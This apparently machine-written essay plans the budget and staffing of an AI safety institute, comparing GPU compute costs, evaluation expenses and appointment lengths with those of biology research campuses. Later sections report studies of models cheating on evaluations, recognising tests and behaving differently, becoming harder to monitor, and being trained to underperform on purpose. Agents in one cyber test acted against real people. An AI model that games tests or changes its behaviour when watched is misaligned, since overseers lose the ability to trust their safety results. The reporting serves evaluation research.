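*Cryo-electron microscopy*, an account of setting up a national facility in Scotland, gives the microscope's running cost. The staffing figure comes from Thermo Fisher Scientific, which advises buyers to make one full-time employee responsible for each machine. Over four years, the hardware would make up about 70% of the cluster's cost, so a founder who buys GPUs commits most of the money on the first day to the part that ages fastest.

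Universities usually charge researchers for time on a microscope. Harvard Medical School's *Pricelist* lists its Krios microscope at $75 an hour for consortium members and $100 for other academics. A $10 million microscope that runs 5,000 hours a year for ten years costs $200 an hour, so members probably pay less than half the full cost. Someone who needs eight hours every three weeks uses about 139 hours a year, so one microscope can serve about 36 such people.

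A GPU cluster is easier to divide among users than laboratory equipment, because a small experiment can use a few GPUs while a large one uses the rest. But its use is harder to limit, since an AI researcher can nearly always think of a larger experiment, whereas a biologist's eight-hour session has an obvious end. An institute would need to ration GPU time, for example with a budget for each group, or a few users could fill the cluster.

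### How quickly they go out of date

A microscope stays useful for a long time. UCLA still rents out a first-generation Krios, and UCLA's *Titan Krios* lists a temporary cut in the internal rate from $70 to $55 an hour in 2026. *New Krios 5 Cryo-TEM from Thermo Fisher* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the newest version can collect data up to 25% faster. A lab with an older machine can make up that difference by booking more time.

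GPUs are replaced much faster than laboratory equipment. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January, NVIDIA earned less than 10% of its AI revenue from the H100, the chip on which Arc trained Evo 2, and most of it from the newer B300.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales would grow 16-fold in three years, so a cluster equal to one thousandth of a quarter's sales when new would equal one sixteen-thousandth three years later. The growth could slow before then. Epoch AI sees some signs of slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

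The old cluster can still do every calculation it did when it was new, though, so its scientific output would not fall to a sixteenth. A refusal study that took an afternoon in 2026 will still take an afternoon in 2029. Nor is a new GPU 16 times as good as one from three years earlier, because sales have grown partly from companies spending more.

Better models also make old hardware more useful. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. If open-weight developers keep making models more capable without making them larger, a cluster from 2026 will be able to run a much more capable model in 2029.

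The institute would fall behind on the largest-scale work. New open-weight models may be too big for the old GPUs, and newer chips are especially good at running agents. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An ageing cluster would therefore suit an interpretability group studying medium-sized models better than an evaluation group that has to run hundreds of long tests on the newest ones.

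### Biology campuses are buying GPUs too

The difference between biology and AI is narrowing, because biology campuses now need a lot of compute too. Janelia's *High Performance Computing* describes a data centre with over 600 GPUs, more than 10,000 CPU cores and 25 petabytes of scientific data. The campus has its own team to run it and rents extra capacity from cloud companies. At $40,000 each, 600 new GPUs would cost $24 million, which is more than the price of three Krios microscopes.

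HHMI's $500 million for AI averages $50 million a year over ten years. HHMI says the programme will be centred at Janelia but also serve more than 300 affiliated labs. The programme includes a new team of AI scientists, engineers and robotics specialists, so only part of the money will go to computers.

Biohub, the biomedical research organisation that grew out of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, plans to expand its computing capacity to 10,000 GPUs by 2028, according to its *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology*. That is about 16 times as many GPUs as Janelia has now, and at $40,000 each, the 10,000 would cost $400 million.

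But Biohub is keeping its laboratories. In April 2026 it committed another $400 million over five years to producing data and to new technologies for measuring, imaging and engineering cells. Its models need far more biological data than anyone has collected, and collecting it requires microscopes and sequencing machines. Biology campuses are adding compute to laboratories that an AI institute could do without.

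An AI institute has little need for its own machine room, even if it decides to own GPUs. Janelia has a good reason to keep its computers near its microscopes, which produce gigabytes of data a second. A single brain map can take up hundreds of terabytes, and sending 300 terabytes over a 10-gigabit connection takes nearly three days. An AI researcher sends a distant data centre a few prompts and a program, and gets back a table of results. If the experiment produces a huge file, the file can stay in the data centre.

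### What interpretability researchers use compute for

Interpretability researchers usually need a whole model in GPU memory. The open-weight model Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. The weights alone would fill 14 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, and in practice a team would use two servers with eight GPUs each. Keeping one copy running all year would cost about $350,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rent assumed earlier for Evo 2's training. A shared copy is probably the nearest thing in interpretability to a shared microscope, and if ten groups split the rent, each would pay $35,000.

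Researchers often also save the internal states, or activations, so that they can analyse them later. The space this takes is

storage = tokens × layers × numbers per layer × bytes per number

Goodfire's work on Evo 2 used 4,096 numbers from one layer for each of a billion letters of DNA. At two bytes per number, that is 8.2 terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary disks. For a large language model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer for each token, saving every layer for a billion tokens would take 960 terabytes, or about 4% of the storage at Janelia. A team can avoid storing so much by recalculating the numbers whenever it needs them, but this uses more GPU time.

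Training an analysis tool can take little compute. Nobody has published the compute used for the Evo 2 autoencoder, but its size allows an estimate. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so collecting the internal states of the 7-billion-parameter version over 1 billion tokens took roughly 1.4 × 10^19 operations. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that takes one GPU about ten hours. The autoencoder has about 268 million weights, and training it at six operations per weight for each token adds about an hour.

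The whole calculation would cost less than $30 at $2.50 an hour. Goodfire certainly spent more, because the team tried several layers and research software rarely runs at full speed. But even a hundred times as much would be less than $3,000. Skilled people took much longer to work out what the features meant, and their salaries would have been far higher than the GPU bill.

Costs rise steeply when researchers retrain a large model. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, because it also stores the pending change to each weight and a record of earlier changes. Ergo would need 17.6 terabytes, or 220 H100s, which is nearly all of the $10 million cluster. Teams need far fewer GPUs if they freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. This is often enough to teach a model to fail chemistry questions on purpose, but it may not reproduce every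 effect of full retraining.

An interpretability group's need for compute is uneven. It can do many studies on a handful of GPUs, and then one experiment may need hundreds for a week.

### What evaluators use compute for

Evaluators spend most of their computing budget on running agents. Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could break into the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The six successes cost about $6,000 in total, some 200 times the estimated cost of one pass of the Evo 2 calculation.

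Long agent runs are expensive because at each step the model processes everything in its working memory, including its instructions, past actions and their results. If every step adds *k* tokens, the model processes about *kn*²/2 tokens over *n* steps. At 500 tokens per step, a 1,000-step run processes about 250 million tokens, and a 10,000-step run processes a hundred times as many. In practice the bill grows more slowly, because companies charge less for text the model has already processed and the agent's software can shorten old material.

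Evaluators also have to repeat their tests. Six successful attacks prove that GLM 5.3 can do the job, but they don't give a precise success rate. To estimate a rate of about 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 trials

If each trial cost $1,000, running 96 trials of one model on one type of task would cost $96,000. To halve the margin of error, the evaluator would have to pay four times as much.

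Falling prices won't solve this. They make old tests cheaper to repeat, but those tests also become less informative. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from using more costly models. An evaluator who wants to know what the best model can do has to pay for it, and next year's best model will probably be able to work on longer tasks.

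Some of the cost of an evaluation is human labor. In July 2026 METR noted that most benchmarks of AI research skill have no human results for comparison, or have them only for 8 or 40 hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, a 40-hour comparison costs $4,000 per person for each task. A funder who pays only for GPUs and tokens would leave these comparisons unfunded.

### AI agents for the staff

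Researchers in both fields now also use AI agents to write code, run experiments and check results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. That is $600,000 over 250 working days. Janelia's entire budget, including salaries, equipment and buildings, is about $217,000 per employee. An institute whose staff used agents as heavily as OpenAI's could spend nearly three times as much per researcher on AI use alone as Janelia spends per employee in total.

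A founder would need to adjust that figure before using it in a budget. OpenAI runs its own models and doesn't pay itself list prices, so its real cost is probably much lower. Its researchers also have good reason to use agents freely, and heavy use doesn't prove good results. Some interviewees complained about poor research judgement and "AI slop".

In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, so the answer deserves some scepticism, but it suggests that an institute that refused to pay for agents would be at a serious disadvantage.

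The figure will also date quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that usage by OpenAI researchers, valued at the same list prices, had recently been growing at that rate. It wouldn't be sensible to extrapolate this over a year, since twelve doublings would multiply the bill by 4,096. A new institute could start at a tenth of OpenAI's level, or $60,000 per researcher, and review the amount every few months, because an annual budget fixed in advance would almost certainly be wrong.

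Evaluators who use a company's agent to write secret test questions for that company's next model are sending the questions to the company they are about to test. They could instead use an open-weight model on GPUs they control. That model would be somewhat weaker, but the company would not hold a copy of the test.

### Whether outside researchers lack compute at all

*Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, a forum post about funding AI safety, reports that the safety researchers its author knows outside AI companies mostly don't feel short of compute, but those inside say they get a lot of value from having "gobs and gobs of compute everywhere".

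The post suggests that the outsiders may not be imaginative enough about what they could do with more compute, having adapted to small budgets by choosing questions that fit them. Its rough guess is that safety research could use about $100 million of compute a year. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would keep roughly 4,600 GPUs running all year, less than half as many as Biohub plans.

The outsiders also have a good case. The company researchers may never see a bill, so they can find extra compute useful even if it isn't worth more than another colleague. According to the post itself, large experiments are fiddly and time-consuming, and many parts of AI safety are shorter of good founders and researchers than of money. A small group with 200 GPUs and nobody who knows how to keep them all in use would probably have been better off with 20 GPUs and another engineer.

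Both groups could be right about their own work. The Evo 2 estimate shows that a team can train a useful analysis tool very cheaply, while retraining a model like Ergo needs more GPUs than most nonprofits have. Evaluators can run short of capacity even when they have money, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI until the company raised their limit on tokens per minute.

A funder could find out at little risk whether a particular institute is short of compute by giving two or three of its groups ten times their usual amount for six months. If the groups take on questions they had previously ruled out, they were short of compute. If they run the same experiments with more repetitions, or leave the GPUs idle, the money should go to people.

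### Renting or buying

Whether it is cheaper to own GPUs depends mainly on how busy they are. Owning wins if the share of time they are in use is higher than

*u* = (*P* + *Lc*) / (8,760 × *Lr*)

Here *P* is the price of a GPU with its share of the servers and network, *L* is its useful life in years, *c* is its running cost per year, and *r* is the hourly rent for a similar GPU. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and the formula ignores resale. With a price of $40,000, a life of four years, running costs of $4,300 a year and a rent of $2.50 an hour, *u* is 65%.

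The break-even utilization, *u*, depends heavily on how long the GPUs last. If they last three years, they have to be busy 81% of the time for owning to cost no more than renting. If they last only two, *u* is 111%, so owning costs more even if they are never idle. If the rent rose to $4, a cluster that lasted four years would break even at 41%.

The price of renting compute could well rise. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce them. In a shortage, cloud companies would raise prices and might serve their largest customers first. An institute could protect itself by reserving capacity a year or more ahead, but it would lose some of the flexibility that makes renting attractive.

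A new institute doesn't know how much it will use its GPUs, so it should rent them for the first year and record their usage. If some are in constant use, for example to run shared copies of open-weight models, it can buy that number and rent more for the occasional large experiment. Janelia combines its own data centre with cloud capacity in much the same way. The institute could put its servers in a commercial data centre to avoid building and cooling a machine room.

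Google and Amazon rent out GPUs and also develop AI models, so an evaluator who depends on either for computing may find it awkward to criticise that company's models. The institute can avoid most of this problem by renting from a cloud company that doesn't develop models.

### Free credits from companies

Companies often give researchers free use of their models. METR says on its website that it has received access and tokens from companies whose risks it has helped assess, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that withdrew its tokens could therefore disrupt METR's everyday work, including work unrelated to that company.

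Such gifts don't prove that METR's judgements are biased, and an evaluator can hardly avoid them when it tests an unreleased model that only the developer can run. But an institute that can afford to pay for tokens should accept free ones only where the company doesn't sell them.

Broad programmes raise less concern than private arrangements. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced models in ChatGPT. It would find it hard to reward friendly researchers and punish critics among so many recipients. But ChatGPT gives no access to a model's internals, so the offer does little for interpretability beyond helping researchers write code.

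Gifts from a chip maker create a weaker conflict of interest, because the institute would not be evaluating the chips. NVIDIA helped Arc with Evo 2 and is a partner in Biohub's data project. An institute should still consider what happens when the gift ends. If its engineers have spent two years writing software for 2,000 free GPUs, it may struggle to carry on with 200.

### Sharing with other institutions

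Biologists have long pooled money for equipment that none of them could afford alone. Four Scottish universities set up a shared microscope facility with £4 million from the Medical Research Council and £1.8 million from the universities and other funders. A smaller American facility, described in *A cost-effective 200 kV cryo-EM core facility*, sells spare microscope time to companies to help cover its costs.

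The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service led by Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, applies the same idea to interpretability. It keeps large open-weight models running on shared GPUs. On an ordinary laptop, a researcher writes a short program that specifies which internal states to read or change, then sends it to the service, which runs it on the model and returns only the results. A researcher could do the whole refusal study this way without renting a GPU.

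A shared service saves money because many people can use one copy of a model, and most need it for only a few minutes at a time. But users have to choose from the models on offer and may have to wait their turn. The service is also poorly suited to retraining a large model, which occupies many GPUs for days and leaves the researcher with a different set of weights. An institute could start its interpretability work on the service and spend its own compute budget on experiments the service can't handle. It could not use the service to study a company's closed model, because nobody would upload one.

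*Just Compute*, a proposal on another forum, would go further by creating a charity that raises billions of dollars, buys the latest chips and gives academics and nonprofits time on them. One reader asked why applicants should prefer time on the charity's cluster to money they could spend on any cloud, or on something else they need more. Another replied that GPU time may be underpriced, because it will be worth much more if AI systems learn to automate valuable research. A charity that already owned chips would then have more GPU time than one that had held cash and had to buy it at the higher price.

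That is a reasonable argument for owning some GPUs, but the proposer conceded that running a data centre would probably be too much overhead. The proposal also aimed to slow AI companies down by taking chips they would have used, which looks hopeless at this scale. A billion dollars would buy 25,000 GPUs at $40,000 each, less than 0.2% of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026.

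A large institute could instead share its compute with outside researchers, as Janelia has done with its microscopes. *An introduction to sample preparation and imaging by cryo-electron microscopy* lists Janelia's facility as open to HHMI-funded scientists based elsewhere. An AI institute that keeps a model like Ergo running for its own groups could let outsiders use it whenever it would otherwise be idle. The institute would have to provide accounts and some technical help and limit dangerous uses, but its GPU costs would hardly rise.

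## Setting the length of programmes and appointments

Biology campuses make long commitments to their scientists and research programmes. Arc funds its investigators for eight years at a time, and in 2019 Janelia planned to support each research area for 15. Both terms are longer than the five years within which an institute will probably want to replace any GPUs it buys. AI methods and tests can lose much of their value even sooner, in under two years, so an institute that copied these terms could end up paying for work it no longer wanted.

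### Why biology campuses commit for so long

Konermann told The Lancet that Arc wanted to "take away the short-term demand to produce output". At the end of an eight-year term, Arc asks the investigator to describe the most striking effect of the work. The effect can be a discovery or a new technology, and it doesn't have to be a paper in a prestigious journal. Arc can then renew the term.

Janelia sets separate terms for people and research areas. New group leaders get renewable five-year contracts, senior ones get seven-year terms renewable once, and nobody has tenure. Research areas get 15-year terms. Rubin and O'Shea planned to run three areas at a time and replace one every five years.

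Janelia's leaders had two reasons for closing a research area on schedule. If the work succeeds, other funders will take it up and Janelia is no longer needed. If it hasn't broken through after 15 years, Janelia should probably give up on it. They doubted anyone could recognise the right moment to stop while the work was going on, so they fixed the date in advance. They also hoped a deadline would create urgency and stop the campus from drifting back to ordinary academic habits.

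Janelia gave tool-building and theory a looser timetable. A good microscope or dye is useful in almost any area of biology, so Janelia had no reason to dismiss the people who make them whenever it changed research areas.

### How Janelia ended two programmes early

In 2019 Janelia began a programme on how the brain produces thought, and in 2022 it began one on the physiology of cells. In June 2026 it decided to close both and to phase out research on rodents. If the programmes wind down over the three years that Janelia is giving its rodent labs, the first will have lasted about ten years and the second about seven.

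The money will go to imaging the whole brain of Danionella, a tiny transparent fish, and to an AI system that helps scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret data. Six to eight rodent labs have to close. According to McMurray, each lab head has about three years to finish projects and find a new post, and gets an additional $1 million for the move. Janelia invited some other scientists to switch to the new projects. The transition payments total $6 million to $8 million, or about 5% to 6% of one year's budget.

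Rubin, now Janelia's head of biology, called replacing the two programmes a "major course correction". He described the scientists in both as first-rate, but said the programmes failed Janelia's main test because the work would happen without Janelia. The directors liked Danionella because the adult fish has see-through skin and lacks the top of its skull, so a microscope can record the whole brain while the animal behaves. Janelia expects the number of its scientists working on the fish to rise from about 10 to 100 or more, according to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026). Janelia still believes in long projects, and O'Shea told NPR she would be "ecstatic" if the scientists understood a single complex behaviour, such as schooling, in ten years.

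Two of the scientists who have to leave told McMurray anonymously that they felt betrayed. One, a group leader, said, "All promises of long-term stability have been broken." Janelia had barred its group leaders from applying for outside grants and encouraged them to take on slow, risky work. The group leader said that four or five years was enough to set up the experiments but not to turn them into papers. This scientist worried about competing for university jobs with few publications and no record of winning grants. The other scientist said HHMI could change its mind at any moment.

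Janelia's directors may well be right about the fish. Outside neuroscientists disagree about it, but a campus that exists to do what others won't has to be able to close good programmes. The scientists also have a strong complaint, because they gave up outside funding in return for stability that Janelia could withdraw. Their contracts ran for five years and the 15 years was only a plan, but people who moved their labs there understandably treated it as a promise.

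An AI institute will probably need to change direction more often than Janelia does, so it should tell candidates exactly which commitments are binding. A careful candidate would value a guarantee of two years' notice, if the institute always honours it, more than a 15-year plan.

### What happened to sparse autoencoders

Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder, a kind of network, to pick out features in Evo 2. Researchers took up the method with great enthusiasm and then partly lost confidence in it, all within about a year and a half.

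The method addresses a problem that researchers call superposition. A model keeps track of far more concepts than there are numbers in its internal state. It can do this because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, and only a few concepts matter for any one token. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. Early versions were trained to minimise

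‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

As before, *x* is the internal state, *x̂* the rebuilt state and *f* the list of features. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so training pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty also shrinks features that should be strong, which is one reason later versions, including the one for Evo 2, keep only the largest features.

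The method became popular in the autumn of 2023, when Anthropic and a separate group of researchers published results on small language models. Within a year Anthropic had used it on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. Anthropic turned up one of these features to produce a version of Claude that kept bringing conversations round to the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI trained an autoencoder on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind published more than 400 autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models.

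Researchers then began to compare the method with simpler ones on practical jobs. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on an attempt to detect harmful requests from a model's internal state. The simple approach is a linear probe, which learns one list of weights *w* and a number *b* and estimates the chance that a request is harmful as

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

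The alternative is to train the probe on a few of the autoencoder's features instead of on *x*. The features can't contain any information that *x* lacks, because the autoencoder computes them from *x*. But the team hoped that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would not fit accidental patterns in the training examples and so would work better on unfamiliar requests.

The simple probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Two academic comparisons from earlier that year, one covering 113 datasets, had also found that simpler methods usually did as well or better.

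Google DeepMind's team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders as a result. It didn't abandon them, since it thought they could still help researchers explore a model without knowing what to look for. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a new set for its Gemma 3 models.

The later work on Evo 2 fits that judgement, since the autoencoder found many interpretable features but was slightly worse than a conventional classifier at finding virus DNA. As of late 2026, sparse autoencoders are useful for exploration but no longer look likely to solve interpretability as a whole.

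A five-year programme on sparse autoencoders approved at the end of 2023 would have had almost four years left when Google DeepMind cut back its work on them. The method lost ground because researchers tested it against simpler alternatives, not because new models made it obsolete. It kept working on larger language models and even on a model of DNA. An institute should therefore test every new method against the simplest available alternative within the first year, and then decide whether to fund it for longer.

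### How quickly tests become too easy

Evaluations go out of date faster, because better models eventually pass them. METR's best-known measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR introduced it in March 2025 using 170 tasks, mostly in programming. The best model then succeeded half the time on tasks that took skilled people a little under an hour, and that length had been doubling about every seven months.

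In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that took people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within a month, Claude Opus 4.6 was almost too good for the new set to measure. METR estimated its task length at about 14.5 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, because a model that passes nearly every task leaves too few failures to show where the fitted curve falls.

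The useful life of such a test set is roughly

life = *D* × log₂(*L*/*T*)

where *D* is the time in which the task length doubles, *L* is the length of the longest tasks in the set, and *T* is the length that the best model can handle when the set is new. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, a set that goes up to 16 hours lasts 22 months if the best model starts at one hour. To get another 22 months, the evaluators need tasks that take people 256 hours. At $100 an hour, paying one person to do one of those tasks costs $25,600. Each extension of the same length multiplies the cost of the human comparison by 16.

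The doubling time can also shrink. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could finish was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. No model had completed one of its simulated attacks, on an industrial control system, until a new version of Claude Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI was already building harder simulations in which the target defends itself.

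Mathematics tests have become too easy for models just as fast. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take specialists hours or days. The leading models then solved less than 2% of them. By September 2026, models had reached 94%. On a 300-question test, a score of 94% leaves only 18 questions on which a better model could improve, and the answer key may be wrong for a few of those.

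Scores can also be too high because the model cheated. A model that exploits a flaw in the scoring program appears to have an ability it may lack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. An institute that still uses an old test therefore has to keep paying people to read the transcripts, because newer models may find flaws that older ones missed.

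METR's measure has lasted much better than its tasks. METR can replace every task and still report a length in hours, much as Janelia could replace GCaMP3 with GCaMP6 and still record calcium. A funder should be willing to support a good measure for many years but expect to pay for a new set of tasks every year or two.

### When the model recognises the test

A test can become unreliable even if it is still hard, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes errors in both directions. A model may look safer than it is because it behaves well when it knows someone is checking, or more dangerous than it is because it behaves badly after working out that a simulation has no real consequences.

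On December 2, 2026, AISI published new evidence on monitorability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the post by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

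The 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of runs, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test, or even be sure of it, and carry on as usual. For a closer measure of the effect on behaviour, an investigator at Anthropic uses interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states in each audit transcript. A judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the safety results.

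In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large one. Giving the correct purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from giving an incorrect one.

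In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a smaller experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Because the line also hinted at the purpose of the test, the result is compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found, even though it may seem to contradict it. peralice calls the result very tentative, after only a couple of days' work.

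Only four days earlier, peralice had published a post reporting that models often keep cheating when it is obvious they are being tested. An institute that had built a two-year project on that finding would have had to rethink the project in its first week.

Models' ability to recognise tests already limits what evaluators can conclude. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed case of any of four frontier models sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants. How reassuring this result is depends on whether the models could tell the test from real work, which the AISI team also studied.

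Interpretability offers a possible remedy. Researchers can look for a direction in the model's internal state that separates tests from ordinary use, weaken it, and run the evaluation again. If the model starts to misbehave, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that such interventions can change the signals of test awareness. But *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns against suppressing all signs of awareness, because a model that thinks its ability is being tested may act differently from one that thinks its safety is being tested. Editing the internal state could also change the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to tests.

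Evaluators need white-box access to use this remedy on a company's model. The remedy is also a good reason to keep interpretability and evaluation in one institute, because the interpretability group can develop the method on open-weight models over several years while the evaluators use the current version on each new release.

### How many models fit into one appointment

Anthropic alone announced at least seven leading models in the first eleven months of 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described the last of these in November as the world's most powerful model. At seven a year, an evaluator with an eight-year appointment would see 56 leading models from this one company, or 32 counting only the Mythos models.

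If a team spent 20 working days on each of the 56, it would use 1,120 days, or about four and a half of its eight years. It would not have time to cover two such companies, even if it never designed a new test.

Some of these releases are small updates, so the institute doesn't need to study them all in the same depth. It could run automated tests on every release and reserve the full team for models that do much better than their predecessors. METR is also moving away from assessing single models at their public release, and considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising for misalignment risk. A team that visits each company once or twice a year can plan its work, however the company numbers its releases.

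### What dates and what lasts

An institute should match the length of each commitment to how long the thing it pays for will last. The periods below are estimates based on the cases above.

| What the institute produces | How long it stays useful | How to fund it |
|---|---|---|
| A score for one model | Months, until the company replaces the model | As a routine cost, with the date and model version on every result |
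| A set of test tasks | One or two years, or less if the answers leak into training data | As a project of up to 18 months, with money set aside for the next set |
| An explanation of one model's internals | As long as people use the model, and as a first guess about its successor | As a project of one or two years, with a check on a second model |
| A method or a measure | Several years, if it does better than simple alternatives | For one year at first, then for three to five after a fair comparison |
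| Software for running experiments | Many years, if engineers maintain it | With permanent staff |
| Skilled researchers | A career | With appointments of five to eight years |

Software is easy to undervalue because it rarely makes headlines. METR released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations, for others to use, and at least one government unit has adopted it. Janelia's looser timetable for tool-builders makes sense in AI too, because a tool like Hawk can run next year's tests as easily as this year's.

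Staff remain useful throughout a long appointment only if the institute hires them for abilities that transfer to new problems. When Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, its researchers could move to other interpretability problems. An engineer who knows only one company's interface would find such a move harder. METR found in early 2026 that AI agents could do days or weeks of engineering where success was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement. An institute making long appointments should therefore value judgement more than programming speed.

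### Long appointments with short projects

A long appointment that contains several short projects is probably best for most researchers. If an institute gives everyone an eight-year appointment and staggers the starting dates, about one eighth of the appointments end each year. If projects last 18 months, two thirds of the projects end each year, so the institute can redirect most of its work within a year without dismissing anyone.

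Evaluators may need long appointments more than interpretability researchers do, even though evaluation results go out of date faster. A secure post makes it easier to write something a company won't like. An evaluator on a two-year contract will soon be looking for another job, and the most likely employers include the companies under evaluation. Confidential work also leaves evaluators with fewer publications to show a university, a problem they share with group leaders leaving Janelia.

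Long appointments carry a financial risk. If appointments last eight years and the institute staggers their start dates evenly, the average one has four years left, so the institute always owes about four years of salaries. A founder with three years of money can't honestly offer those terms. Letting the institute end any appointment with two years' notice would limit what it owes to two years of salaries, but these terms are less generous, and some candidates will go elsewhere.

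### Teams with an end date

Some work, such as building a new set of tests or examining one company for six months, needs more people than one group has. An institute can set up a team for it with a fixed end date, after which the members return to their own groups. They keep their jobs when the team closes, so they have less reason to invent work to extend the team.

Rubin and O'Shea expected a deadline to prevent drift. A deadline 18 months away is close enough to force choices, but one 15 years away has little effect on what people do this year. A team's tools may be abandoned when it closes, so the institute's permanent engineers should agree at the start which tools they will maintain. A team that has to be rebuilt every 18 months under a new name should become permanent, as GENIE did at Janelia.

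### A reserve for changes of direction

An institute also needs people and money for unplanned problems. In August 2026 AISI reported that its AI agents had taken action against real people during a cybersecurity test. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and put several teams to work on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test design. By October 1 it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An institute that had promised donors all of its engineers' time for named projects would have struggled to respond so quickly.

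A founder could begin by leaving a tenth of the annual budget uncommitted and letting the director spend it without asking the donors. The reserve should pay for staff time as well as compute, because spare money doesn't help if everyone is busy. The director should report how the money was used, and shouldn't move unspent money into ordinary budgets at the end of a quiet year. If that happens twice, the groups will come to depend on the money and it will no longer be available as a reserve.

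The reserve can also pay for fair treatment when a programme closes. Janelia's payments of $1 million per lab were small compared with its budget, but the labs received them along with unwelcome news they had not expected. An institute could include in the terms of each appointment a notice period, funding for a move, and permission to apply for outside grants from the day notice is given. That permission would have met one of the Janelia group leader's complaints at almost no cost.

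### Signs that the term is wrong

A reviewer can usually spot a badly chosen term before it ends.

| Where to look | Too long | Too short |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Reports still rely on a test where the best models score above 90%. | Teams reuse old tests because nobody has time to build new ones. |
| Methods | A group has gone more than a year without comparing its method with a simpler one. | Groups drop a method after one bad result, before trying it on a second model. |
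| People | Hardly anyone has changed projects in three years. | Evaluators apply for jobs at the companies they are assessing. |
| Software | Engineers maintain tools that no current project uses. | Each new team rewrites the same tools. |
| Money | The director can't respond to an incident until a grant ends. | Group leaders spend months of every year preparing for renewal. |

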